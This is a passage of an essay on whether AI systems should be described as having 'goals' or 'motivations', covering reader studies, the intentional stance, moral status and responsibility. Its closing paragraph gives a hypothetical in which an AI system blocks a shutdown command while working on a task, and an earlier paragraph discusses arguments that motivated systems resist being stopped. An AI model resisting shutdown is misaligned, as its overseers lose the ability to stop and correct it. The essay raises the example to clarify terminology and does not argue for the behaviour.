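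A more basic problem with the proposal is that "goal-like" has no clear meaning until someone defines "goal". If a goal is an outcome that a system restores after disturbances, the thermostat has one. If a goal requires experience, "goal-like" suggests that the system has no experiences, which is a claim about its mind and, for a language model, may be the claim that people disagree about.

Changing the words may also affect readers less than people hope. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, gave 529 people a news story that described language models either in human terms or as computation. The wording made no difference to the mental capacities they ascribed to the models. They rated ChatGPT above infants and animals for thinking, and below both for experience. The study used only one story, and people who already had firm opinions about ChatGPT may have been hard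 to sway. Stone also didn't test whether a reader who accepts that a system has a "motivation" goes on to infer that it has feelings.

Other writers keep the mental terms and add a disclaimer. Following Dennett's intentional stance, *Tools Agents and Sycophantic Things* describes models as intending, wanting or aiming at things where this helps to predict them, and takes no position on whether they have minds. It also mentions David Chalmers's term "quasi-agent". *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) instead distinguishes "agency", a kind of process, from "agent", a system with a certain internal architecture. A reader can then accept that the process is occurring without accepting that an agent is carrying it out.

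The definition can instead be so broad that even a bottle cap qualifies. The cap makes it more likely that water will stay in the bottle, so in a very thin sense it "wants" to keep the water in. People who defend this approach know that others will find it frustratingly general, but they would rather include too much and then study the differences, such as how fragile each thing's abilities are. A bottle cap, for example, can't put itself back on once someone has unscrewed it.

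The best argument for this policy is that saying something "isn't really an optimiser" can falsely reassure people. A landmine doesn't search for anything or correct its aim, but people have optimised it to do harm, and it does. That is a good reason for safety researchers to study such things, but a poor reason to say that they want anything, because we can easily describe the landmine's effects in other words. If we did say that a landmine wants something, we would need a new word for what a heat-seeking missile does and a landmine doesn't.

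### A working rule

In a draft, McCarthy (1983) suggested that describing a machine in human terms is a good idea when it conveys something "that cannot as conveniently be said some other way". By this test, "goal" is usually worth using for a thermostat, since the alternative is a long sentence about temperatures and disturbances. "Motivation" isn't, because "goal" is just as convenient and less likely to mislead.

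A reasonable rule is to call the outcome a goal, and to use the word "motivation" only when the argument depends on something more, such as a need or a feeling. The writer should then say what it is and give evidence for it.

| Question | What the broad sense provides | What else we need to know |
|---|---|---|
| What will the system do? | The outcome it tends to restore | Its options, its limits and how far ahead it looks |
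| How should we build or repair it? | A target to specify and test | Which part sets the target |
| Does it matter morally what happens to it? | Very little | Whether it has feelings or other interests |
| Who is responsible for what it did? | The outcome it was pushing towards | Who set the goal, and what they could foresee |

The broad sense of "goal" is a poor guide to moral status. A thermostat with too weak a heater may fall short of its goal all winter without being wronged. A patient who wakes during surgery but can't move may not be pushing towards any outcome, yet what happens to that patient matters a great deal. Finding that an AI system has a goal is therefore weak evidence that it has interests, and finding no goal wouldn't show that it lacks them.

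The broad sense is more helpful with responsibility, as long as we use it to trace causes back to people. Suppose a tenant falls ill because a flat stayed at 50°F all winter. If the thermostat was set to 50°F, we would ask who set it and why. If it was set to 70°F and the heater was too small, we would ask who chose the heater. We could blame the machine itself only if it could do much more, probably including understanding reasons for acting differently. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* notes that "agency" in computer science, which covers a program that picks actions by a utility function, is narrower than the psychological notion. A research agent can have agency in the computer science sense without being able to answer for a paper's mistakes.

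Some writers will have good reasons to keep the word "motivation", for instance because they are discussing Bostrom. They can check their arguments by replacing the word with a description of what the system does. For example, someone might argue that the route program will resist being stopped because it has a motivation and motivated things resist being stopped. The second premise then becomes "things that tend to produce certain outcomes resist being stopped", which is false of the route program.

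The same check works on arguments meant to reassure. Someone might argue that computers are safe because they have no feelings and therefore no motivation, and nothing without motivation keeps pushing towards an outcome. If "motivation" means feelings, the last claim is false, because a thermostat has no feelings and can still hold a room at 70°F.

It is often best to describe the behaviour in enough detail that the reader doesn't need either word. Suppose testers find that an AI system blocks a shutdown command while it is working on a task, but lets the command run once the task is done. "The system wanted to survive" would be shorter, but it would lead readers to expect it to resist shutdown after the task as well.
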